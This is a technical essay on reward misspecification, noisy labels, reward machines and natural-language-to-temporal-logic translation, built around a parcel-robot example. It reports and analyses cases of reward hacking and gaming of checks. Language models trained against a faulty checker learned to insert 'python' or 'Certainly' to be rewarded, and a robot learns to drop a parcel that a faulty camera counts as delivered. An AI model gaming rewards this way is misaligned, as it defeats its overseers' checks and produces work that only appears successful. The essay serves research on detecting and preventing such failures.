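A designer may accept that labels are sometimes wrong and ask how much harm that does. Let the labels at each step be wrong with probability at most ε under the policy in use, and let a run last T steps. If every label in a run is right, the run satisfies the rule exactly when the record shows that it does. The chance of at least one wrong label is at most Tε, whether or not the errors are independent. Therefore

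P(rule truly satisfied) ≥ P(rule satisfied on the record) − Tε

With an error rate of 1% and 50 steps, Tε is 0.5, so a robot that satisfies the rule in 98% of runs according to the recorded labels might actually satisfy it in only 48%. The true loss is usually smaller than 0.5, because the chance of at least one error in 50 steps is about 39% if errors are independent, and many wrong labels do not affect the verdict. But a designer who wants to guarantee a loss of no more than 0.01 needs an error rate of one step in 5,000. Since ε is the chance that any fact at a step is labelled wrongly, five facts with an error rate of 1% each can raise it to 5%.

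The phrase "under the policy in use" matters because the same camera can have different error rates under different policies. Suppose the designer tests the camera on 1,000 runs, of which 999 are proper deliveries and one ends with a drop in the corridor. One label in 2,999 is wrong, or about 0.03%. The robot then trains on the recorded reward and learns to drop the parcel every time. Each run now has two labels, one of which is wrong, so the same camera has an error rate of 50%.

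### Errors that training seeks out

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, deliberately built faults of this kind into a checker. They trained two small language models to add and subtract decimal numbers, rewarding them whenever the checker accepted an answer. With a correct checker, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. Moderate random errors in the checker slowed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy.

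By contrast, the models learned to exploit errors that depended on the answer. When the checker also accepted any response containing the word "python", they learned to write something that looked like a program, followed by an invented result. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports a final accuracy of 0.6%, against 85.6% with the correct checker. When the accepted word was "Certainly", the models mostly put it in front of otherwise sound reasoning, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.

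The initial error rate did not predict these results. One faulty checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one, and after about 50 training steps it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the models produced. Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted range to cover only one side of the right answer. The new checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but training with it led to a worse final result.

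How often the models already produced the rewarded pattern did matter, as did whether responses with that pattern tended to be right. Patterns that were rare and went with wrong answers faded out during training, so models do not always exploit the errors they could. Gupta and Joshi also report training on programming tasks with leaky tests, where the reward rose without any change in accuracy on other tests, and the share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps. They conclude that whether a model can find and reproduce an error matters more than how often the error occurs. That seems to me the right reading of the evidence, but the evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

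Withholding reward from successes tends to do less damage than rewarding failures. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) found that the difference was large, since an agent that misses some rewards can still learn from the rest. In an extreme test by Egashira and colleagues, the checker rejected every answer written in English, and one model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving.

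Roboticists encountered the problem earlier, with image classifiers that decide whether a robot has succeeded. According to *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019), a policy can reach states unlike any in the classifier's training data, and the classifier can wrongly label them as successes. Preventing this in advance would require examples of failure from the whole state space, so a person labels selected states during training instead. *SERL* (2024) describes an automatic remedy that adds every state the robot visits to the classifier's examples of failure and retrains the classifier after each round. This also labels real successes as failures, so the original examples of success have to outweigh the mislabeled ones.

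Optimising a wrong reward can even improve the true return for a while. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) optimised mixtures of a true reward and a random one in small environments, with increasing pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return first rose and then fell. They explain this geometrically. The visit frequencies of all policies form a solid with flat faces, and more optimisation moves the policy along its surface in the direction of the wrong reward. At first this often increases the true return too, until the policy reaches a corner where further gains in the wrong reward lower the true return.

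### When a wrong reward is safe to maximise

We could ask for a reward that is imperfect but never misleading. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. Ties are allowed, so an unhackable reward may rank two policies equally even when the other reward does not.

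Their example is a robot that should clean three rooms of equal importance. A reward for cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, although it leaves out the kitchen. A reward for the attic alone leaves out the other two rooms and is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both of the others.

That example has only eight policies. Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove that when policies can randomise, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. For example, if the parcel robot's camera gives half credit for a drop, the drop has a recorded return of 0.45, and the three policies in the table are in a compatible order. But a robot that carries the parcel onward with probability 0.1, and otherwise puts it back and starts again, has a return of about 0.30 under either reward.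 That is worse than dropping the parcel under the recorded reward but better under the intended one.

Considering only nearly optimal policies does not help either. A robot that delivers in 98% of runs and drops the parcel in the rest has a recorted return of 0.803 and an intended return of 0.794. One that always delivers, but sometimes puts the parcel back first, can have a return of 0.798 under both rewards. The two rewards still rank these policies in opposite orders, though the intended returns now differ by only 0.004.

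The definition is too strict for most purposes, as its inventors concede. With half credit, the pair counts as hackable even though the best policy is still to deliver and a fully trained robot does no harm. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more forgiving test, which a wrong reward fails only if optimising it leaves the agent with a lower true return than some base policy. If the hesitant robot is the base policy, the camera with half credit passes because training raises the true return from 0.30 to 0.81, while the camera with full credit fails because training lowers it to zero.

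Skalse, Howe and colleagues show that a useful unhackable reward exists for any finite set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that the original proof needs, which is that the policies' visit frequencies do not all lie on one line. It also extends the analysis to wrong models of the environment, such as those used for planning. The result for randomised policies is just as negative, and for finitely many policies there is no matching guarantee that a wrong but safe model exists.

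### What the data cannot settle

Hand-written descriptions are easy to get wrong, but Watanabe (2026) argues in *The Off-Support Barrier* that the right description of a safety constraint cannot, in general, be learned from data. Two settings of a network's weights can give the same output on every input in the data but different outputs elsewhere. If the constraint concerns those other inputs, one setting may satisfy it and the other violate it. Both fit the data equally well, so no amount of such data can distinguish them.

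Giving more weight to rare examples therefore does not help, because it adds no new inputs. A prior preference for the safe setting would have to contain the constraint already, so it only moves the problem to the choice of prior.

The argument is sound, but it depends on inputs that never occur in the data. If the camera's training pictures include no parcel on a corridor floor, two cameras can give the same output for every training picture and different outputs for the drop. If one picture in a thousand shows such a parcel, enough data will distinguish the two cameras. The result doesn't determine which of the two settings training will find, and networks often do extend correctly to new inputs. But it rules out proving from the data alone that training has found the correct setting.

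Additional assumptions can fill part of the gap. Suppose the designer learns the reward from an expert's demonstrations and knows that the expert acts optimally. The expert could have dropped the parcel and never did, so the reward for dropping it must be below 0.9. The results of Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues imply that the demonstrations constrain rewards much less in a side room that the expert never enters. Those rewards can be almost anything, as long as they don't make entering the room attractive.

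Watanabe accepts that a constraint can be proved once someone has precisely stated it and the inputs it covers. For a small network, a program can divide those inputs into boxes and bound the output on each. But Watanabe says verification "does not tell you which B matters", where B is the constraint.

### Can anyone inspect the description?

Defenders of formal methods can reasonably reply that every method relies on some description of the task. When that description is a formula with a list of named facts, people can at least read it, which they can't do with a reward model's weights.

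Automatic searches can find some faults in formal specifications. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five collections of mathematical problems written for the proof checker Lean. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the intended problem. Automatic searches produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically certified. The findings included false statements and theorems that hold only because nothing satisfies their assumptions. The same kind of search would find that a robot can satisfy "always, if carrying, then eventually delivered" by never picking anything up, but it couldn't determine whether the designer would object.

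People are worse at checking temporal-logic rules than the reply assumes. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people to check such rules for a game of capture the flag on a grid. For each of 30 cases, they had to decide whether every plan that met the rules would win (a "valid" case), whether some such plan could lose, or whether no plan could meet the rules at all. They were right 45% of the time. Half of the cases in the pool were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

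The mistakes were also dangerous, because participants usually recognised valid rules but missed most of the ones that allowed a loss. Translating the formulas into indented English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat better. Participants were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Most of the 62 were not specialists, and an engineer with software and a week to work should do better. Still, Siu and colleagues found 25 papers that claimed such descriptions were interpretable, and none had tested the claim on people other than its authors.

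Even a perfect reader would have approved the parcel robot's formula, because the fault is in the camera. But the formula does provide a short list of words on which everything depends, including "delivered". A designer can test that word by putting a parcel on the corridor floor and checking the camera's output.

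## Measured errors in labels, formulas and plans

A camera that fails the corridor test may still be right 99% of the time, but even then many of its detections can be false. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* gives the example of a robot in a grid of 108 cells, two of which contain a coffee machine. The robot's sensor detects a machine 99% of the time when there is one, and gives a false alarm 1% of the time when there is none. If the robot is equally likely to be in any cell, the probability that a detection is correct is

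(0.99 × 2) / (0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 106) ≈ 0.65

Researchers have measured errors in labels, formulas, automata and the plans that language models write. A false alarm is unlikely in any one cell, but 53 times as many cells can cause one.

### When the agent loses track of its progress

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, studied agents that cannot see the true labels. During training, a reward machine computes the correct reward from the true labels. But the agent has to infer the machine's state using a detector that can be wrong. In one example, a robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot. It cannot tell gold from pyrite, a worthless mineral that looks similar, and has only an estimate of how likely each cell is to contain gold.

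Li, Chen and colleagues prove that the choice of detector does not affect the best policy. The detector's output depends only on what the agent has observed and done, so an agent that remembers all of this does not need the detector. They also prove that an agent that observes the complete state can do just as well without seeing the true labels. An agent that observes only part of the state can do much worse without them. Suppose a hidden coin flip decides which of two buttons gives a reward of 1 at every step. An agent with a label that reveals the result can always press the right button, but an agent without the label can only guess once training is over and it no longer sees rewards.

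A learner may still settle on a worse policy, as it may with a bad potential. Li, Chen and colleagues compared three ways of tracking the machine's state. The naive method treats the detector's most likely output as correct. Independent belief updating (IBU) keeps a probability for every machine state and treats the detector's outputs at different steps as independent. Temporal dependency modelling (TDM) trains a network to predict the machine's state from the whole history.

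Treating the answers as independent can cause serious errors. If a cell contains gold with probability 0.3, digging there again doesn't raise the probability of finding gold, because the cell either contains gold or doesn't. But IBU calculates the probability of having found gold after k digs as 1 − 0.7^k, which is 0.51 after two digs and 0.97 after ten. The table shows what the trained agents typically did.

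| Environment | Naive | IBU | TDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mining | Digs up pyrite and takes it to the depot | Digs in the same cell again and again | Digs in several cells |
| Traffic light | Reverses through red lights | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Kitchen | Does the chores | Stays outside the kitchen | Does the chores |

In the traffic-light task, the agent fetches a package and pays a penalty on returning home if it has run a red light. Its camera faces forward, so it cannot see the light while reversing. Since the light is usually not red, the naive method never records a violation. In the kitchen task, each chore is already done at the start with probability 1/3, and IBU counts that chance again at every step. After ten steps outside the kitchen, it puts the probability that any given chore is done at 98%, so the agent has little reason to go in.

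Over eight runs per environment, TDM learned about as fast as agents with the true labels and reached similar returns. Agents with memory that did not use the reward machine made little progress. But TDM needs training data for each reward machine. In all but the gold-mining task, the researchers used 2,000 episodes from a random policy, with the true labels and machine states. If a random policy seldom gets past the first stage of a task, the data will contain few examples of later stages.

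A general-purpose model can replace the trained detector in some cases. When Li, Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to identify the colour of the cell under the agent, its labels were nearly as useful for tracking the machine's state as those from a detector they had trained for the task. They used these labels with the naive method and IBU, which have the same weaknesses with any detector.

In a fourth environment, where a robot car had to touch a pillar of a given colour, all three methods led to good policies, even though the naive method and IBU tracked the machine's state poorly on random runs. Those two methods were least certain when the car was at the edge of the distance that counts as touching. The trained cars could avoid this uncertainty by driving closer, since an agent can learn to work around a bad detector when its reward is correct.

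### Rewards computed from learned labels

Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, trained agents that never saw the correct reward. They first trained a network to detect facts, such as whether a drawer was open or the robot had lifted the red box, using a fixed set of recorded runs labelled with the true facts at each step. Given a new task as a reward machine, the agent computed its own reward from the network's labels.

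They then scored each policy with the true labels. In a grid world, the agents visited a red, a green and a blue triangle in the right order every time. Agents controlling a simulated robot arm learned to pick up three boxes in turn, although no recording showed the robot handling more than one. The lowest score was 0.61 out of 1, in a task where the robot had to find a green box, sometimes in a closed drawer, and lift it.

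The agents also received a potential. For each fact, the researchers used the recordings to estimate how close a state was to making it true and how close to making it false. They combined the estimates by taking the larger for "or" and the smaller for "and". This is crude because the smaller value can be positive even when two facts can never hold together. But if the potential is zero at the end of the episode, such errors do not change the best policy for the learned reward. In the robot-arm tasks, agents earned no reward without the potential or with one defined only over automaton states.

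For comparison, another network learned from the same recordings to predict the reward for each whole task. In the robot-arm tasks, agents trained on its predictions achieved a high predicted return but almost no return under the true labels, so a designer who saw only the predicted return would have thought the training had succeeded. The detector of individual facts probably did better because each fact occurs in many recordings, while a complete task may occur in none.

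Li, Klassen and colleagues could make this comparison because they wrote a program that reads the true facts from the simulator. With a real robot, someone would have to watch the runs and mark the facts by hand.

### Formulas that are valid and wrong

Even with correct labels, a language model must still translate the instruction into a formula. Researchers score the formula on validity and meaning. It is valid if it follows the grammar of temporal logic, and its meaning is correct if the runs that satisfy it are exactly those that satisfy a reference formula. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a translation system that forces its output to follow the grammar and repairs faulty formulas. The table compares this system with general-purpose models on the same test.

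| System | Valid (%) | Right meaning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no examples | 67.4 | 8.3 |
| GPT-4o, five examples | 78.2 | 14.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five examples | 79.8 | 15.4 |
| NeuroNL2LTL | 93.7 | 27.8 |

NeuroNL2LTL also tests whether its formulas are satisfiable (some run satisfies them) and non-trivial (some run violates them). Of all its outputs, 86.2% passed both tests and the grammar check. Only 27.8% of all outputs had the right meaning, so at least two thirds of the formulas that passed were wrong.

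The parcel robot shows how this can happen. From the instruction "if you are carrying the parcel, deliver it", a model might produce

G(carrying → delivered)

This requires "delivered" to hold at the same moment as "carrying", which is impossible. The correct formula replaces "delivered" with "F delivered". The wrong one passes all three tests because it is syntactically valid and some runs satisfy it while others don't. But the only runs that satisfy it are ones where the robot never picks up a parcel.

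GPT-4o made a similar mistake with a real requirement in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025). Its formula required a system to set an output immediately on entering a mode, although the requirement allowed a delay. Without examples, it correctly translated 49 of 112 requirements (44%) from two aerospace systems. The same model scored 8.3% without examples on the NeuroNL2LTL test, so a model's accuracy on one set of instructions is a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

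More recent results are better. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) concludes that current models, given only a few examples, are accurate enough to be useful in practice. Some of their errors are hard to spot because the formula looks like a correct "if this, then later that" rule but is true of different runs than the correct formula. Every model correctly translated one requirement that the researchers had rated as hard. That requirement contained many facts, but its structure was close to that of the logic.

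*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a benchmark of 1,475 formulas. Models failed more often when the formula needed a larger automaton or had more deeply nested temporal operators. Sentence length predicted failure less reliably. Short instructions about order and repetition, such as "charge after every second delivery", therefore need special care.

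Some of the measured error comes from the tests themselves. *LTLGuard* (2026) reports that one sentence in an established test set makes no sense in English, and that its intended meaning is unclear even from the reference formula. Even so, the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found no study in which fewer than 10% of translations had the wrong meaning in open-ended tasks. It also warns that an unsafe plan can pass a check against a wrong formula, which gives false assurance.

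### What a violation rate of zero covers

A designer can check each generated formula against a list of safety restrictions and reject any formula that allows a run to break one. A violation rate of 0% then means that every run satisfying an accepted formula also obeys the listed restrictions. Like Agent-C's perfect compliance, this figure mainly shows that the filter works.

Passing this check does not show that the formula describes the task. Suppose the user wants the robot to deliver the parcel and then charge, and the only restriction is "never collide". The formula "eventually delivered, eventually charging and never a collision" passes, although it allows the robot to charge before delivering. An impossible formula, such as "always carrying and eventually delivered", also passes, because no run satisfies it and so no run can satisfy it while breaking a restriction. A satisfiability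 test would catch the impossible formula, but not the one that allows the wrong order.

The figure also does not cover restrictions missing from the list or facts that the camera detects wrongly, which limit a shield in the same way.

### Correcting an automaton from experience

Training can reveal some errors that comparing formulas cannot. *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents LARL-RM, which prompts a language model for an automaton that describes the task and uses that automaton to speed up learning. When one of the agent's runs contradicts the automaton, LARL-RM writes a new prompt and obtains an automaton consistent with that run. The paper proves that the agent converges to an optimal policy.

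Suppose the model generates an automaton for the parcel robot that treats the pick-up as the end of the task. When the robot picks up the parcel and receives no reward, this result contradicts the automaton, which is then replaced. This correction works only if the error leads to a reward that contradicts the automaton. If the faulty camera triggers the reward when the robot drops the parcel in the corridor, there is no counterexample, and the robot learns to drop the parcel.

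When labels are noisy, a single counterexample is weak evidence against a reward machine, because the labels may be wrong. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* therefore describes Prob-IRM, a method that gives each state of the reward machine a probability. After every episode, Prob-IRM compares these probabilities with the true outcome (success, failure or an unfinished task). The error is −ln p, where p is the probability the machine gave that outcome. For a delivery that actually happened, the error is 0.11 if the machine gave it a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if the probability was 0.01. When the average error exceeds a threshold, Prob-IRM learns a new machine from the recorded runs and keeps it only if it fits those runs better than the old one.

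In grid worlds and in a task with moving balls, agents that used Prob-IRM did about as well as agents with handwritten reward machines and better than agents that relied on a neural network's memory. But Prob-IRM updates its probabilities by the same rule as IBU, so a sensor that misreads the same scene every time could mislead it in the same way.

Prob-IRM would notice the fault in the corridor, provided the true outcome came from the customer. Each time the robot dropped the parcel, the machine would give success a high probability while the customer still had no parcel, and the average error would rise. Learning a new machine would not help, though. Before learning, the program deletes steps at which no fact holds and merges repeated labels, so that

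carrying, carrying, delivered

becomes "carrying, delivered". That is also the record of a drop in the corridor, so the designer has to fix the camera or add another fact, such as "at the customer's door".

Prob-IRM assumes that the outcome is always right, for instance because a person supervises the task. If the outcome came from the same camera, Prob-IRM would detect no error.

### Plans that the completion check could not read

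Many systems have a language model write a plan in ordinary words instead of formulas. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba tested such a planner separately from the potentials covered by their invariance proposition. They had Qwen-2.5, an open model with 14 billion parameters, write plans for 20 tasks in MiniGrid (the family of grid worlds that includes DoorKey) and compared these with subgoals they had written by hand.

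The program could read every plan, but on average a plan covered only 54.8% of the correct subgoals. Plans were also too long, averaging 8 subgoals when about 3.6 would have been enough. More than 5 of the 8 matched nothing in the correct list. Many described single movements, such as turning left to face a wall.

The true coverage could be higher or lower than 54.8%, because the grading compares words. A subgoal counts as a match if it contains at least half of the important words in the correct one, ignoring words of fewer than three letters. For "pick up the key", the important words are "pick" and "key". "Drop the key" would therefore match because it contains "key", while "collect the yellow object" would not, even if that object is the key.

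The researchers then trained agents in a small version of DoorKey, with three runs of 30,000 steps for each method. A separate program detected completed subgoals by looking for phrases such as "pick up" or "unlock the door" in the plan. The planner wrote subgoals such as "Move down to reach the wall", which the program did not recognise. It marked no subgoals as complete in any of the three runs, so the agent never moved past the first subgoal of any plan.

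Agents with a planner succeeded in 9.3% of episodes, compared with 28.1% for agents without one. This difference shows little, because the uncertainty ranges overlap and training was much too short for either method to do well. The count of zero completed subgoals is much clearer evidence of the fault. Testing the plans or the completion program alone would not have revealed it, because each worked as written.

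Hounwanou and colleagues suggest asking a language model whether each subgoal is complete. This would solve the problem of wording, but the model is given only a short description of the state. If that description incorrectly lists the parcel as delivered, the model will probably label the subgoal complete.

### Good results with unmeasured errors

A system can also perform well even if nobody knows how often its symbols are wrong. *GLARE* (2026) trains language-model agents by extracting events from each run, translating them into temporal-logic formulas and compiling the formulas into automata that give reward for progress. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, its success rate beat that of group relative policy optimisation by 12.1% and that of language models used as judges by 8.1%, with 15% of the judges' compute.

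Success is measured in the environment itself, so the events must have been accurate enough to help. But the success rate does not show how often events were false or how much the false ones hurt performance. Suppose two attempts to heat a potato both fail, but the program wrongly records "heated" for one of them. The automaton moves forward, so that attempt scores higher than the other, and training makes the agent more likely to repeat it. An experimenter could measure the effect by inserting false events at a known rate, as others have done with wrong answers from a vision model.

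### Asking a person about well-chosen runs

The capture-the-flag study showed that people often misjudge formulas, but they may find it easier to judge a single run. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes a program that uses such judgments. The program keeps a list of all formulas up to a certain size that agree with the person's answers so far. It picks two that differ in meaning, finds a run that satisfies only one of them, and asks the person whether that run is acceptable. Either answer eliminates at least one formula.

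Suppose the program is choosing between "eventually delivered and eventually charging" and "delivered, and charging at some later step". It can show the user a run in which the robot charges, delivers the parcel and stops, which satisfies only the first formula. The user can judge this run without reading any logic, and if they reject it, the first formula is wrong.

Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 target formulas, using a program to simulate the person's answers. When the learner compared all the remaining candidates, it found a formula equivalent to the target in every run, with up to 5.1 million candidates. A proof guarantees this result if the target is among the candidates and the answers are correct. The learner needed an average of 16.2 answers when any sequence of events was allowed and 12.5 in four standard environments, including the answers for the initial examples. The simulated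 person never made a mistake, and the learner knew the size of the target almost exactly, so real users may have to answer more questions or may end up with the wrong formula.

The person can also give hints, such as "something required is missing". Correct hints reduced the number of questions by up to 16%. Wrong hints did no lasting harm if the program used them only to decide which candidates to compare first. When the program used them to exclude candidates, wrong hints about the type of requirement reduced the number of successful runs in the standard environments from 80 out of 80 to 43. Roy and Huang assume that someone has already translated more detailed hints into formulas correctly, which the figures above give reason to doubt.

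They also tried a reduced version that compares only three rival formulas before stopping, and tested its final formulas on random runs. In the standard environments, 135 of these formulas were wrong. Testing on 60 random runs exposed 3 of them, and testing on 300 exposed 21. The rest disagreed with the target on at most 0.2% of random runs. These formulas are accurate by the usual standard, but training can still lead an agent to the runs on which they are wrong.

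This method finds errors in the formula, because the person judges a sequence of facts. If the camera wrongly reports a delivery, a user who reads "carrying, delivered" will accept the run, but one who watches a video of it and sees the parcel lying in the corridor will reject it and reveal the camera's error.

### Which checks reach the world

We can apply the same test to the other checks by asking whether each would detect the drop in the corridor.

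| Check | What it compares | Detects the drop? |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar and satisfiability | A formula with the rules of logic | No |
| List of restrictions | A formula with other formulas | No |
| Questions about sequences of facts | A formula with the user's intention | No |
| Counterexamples from the reward | An automaton with the reward | Only if the reward does not depend on the camera |
| Customer's confirmation | The machine's verdict with the outcome | Yes |
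| Facts marked by a person who watches the run | Labels with the world | Yes |

The first two checks test only internal consistency. They take little work and are worth running because a formula that cannot be satisfied is useless however well the camera works. Questions about sequences of facts also consider what the user wants, but they assume the labels are correct. The checks in the last two rows take more work because they need information from outside the representation.

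Such checks can catch more errors if the designer chooses the runs carefully. If the robot drops the parcel in one run in a thousand before training, a person would need to watch about 3,000 random runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a drop. If training raises the share to one in ten, 29 runs are enough. It therefore makes sense to repeat the check as the policy changes, especially when the recorded return suddenly improves, and to begin where a dropped parcel does no harm.
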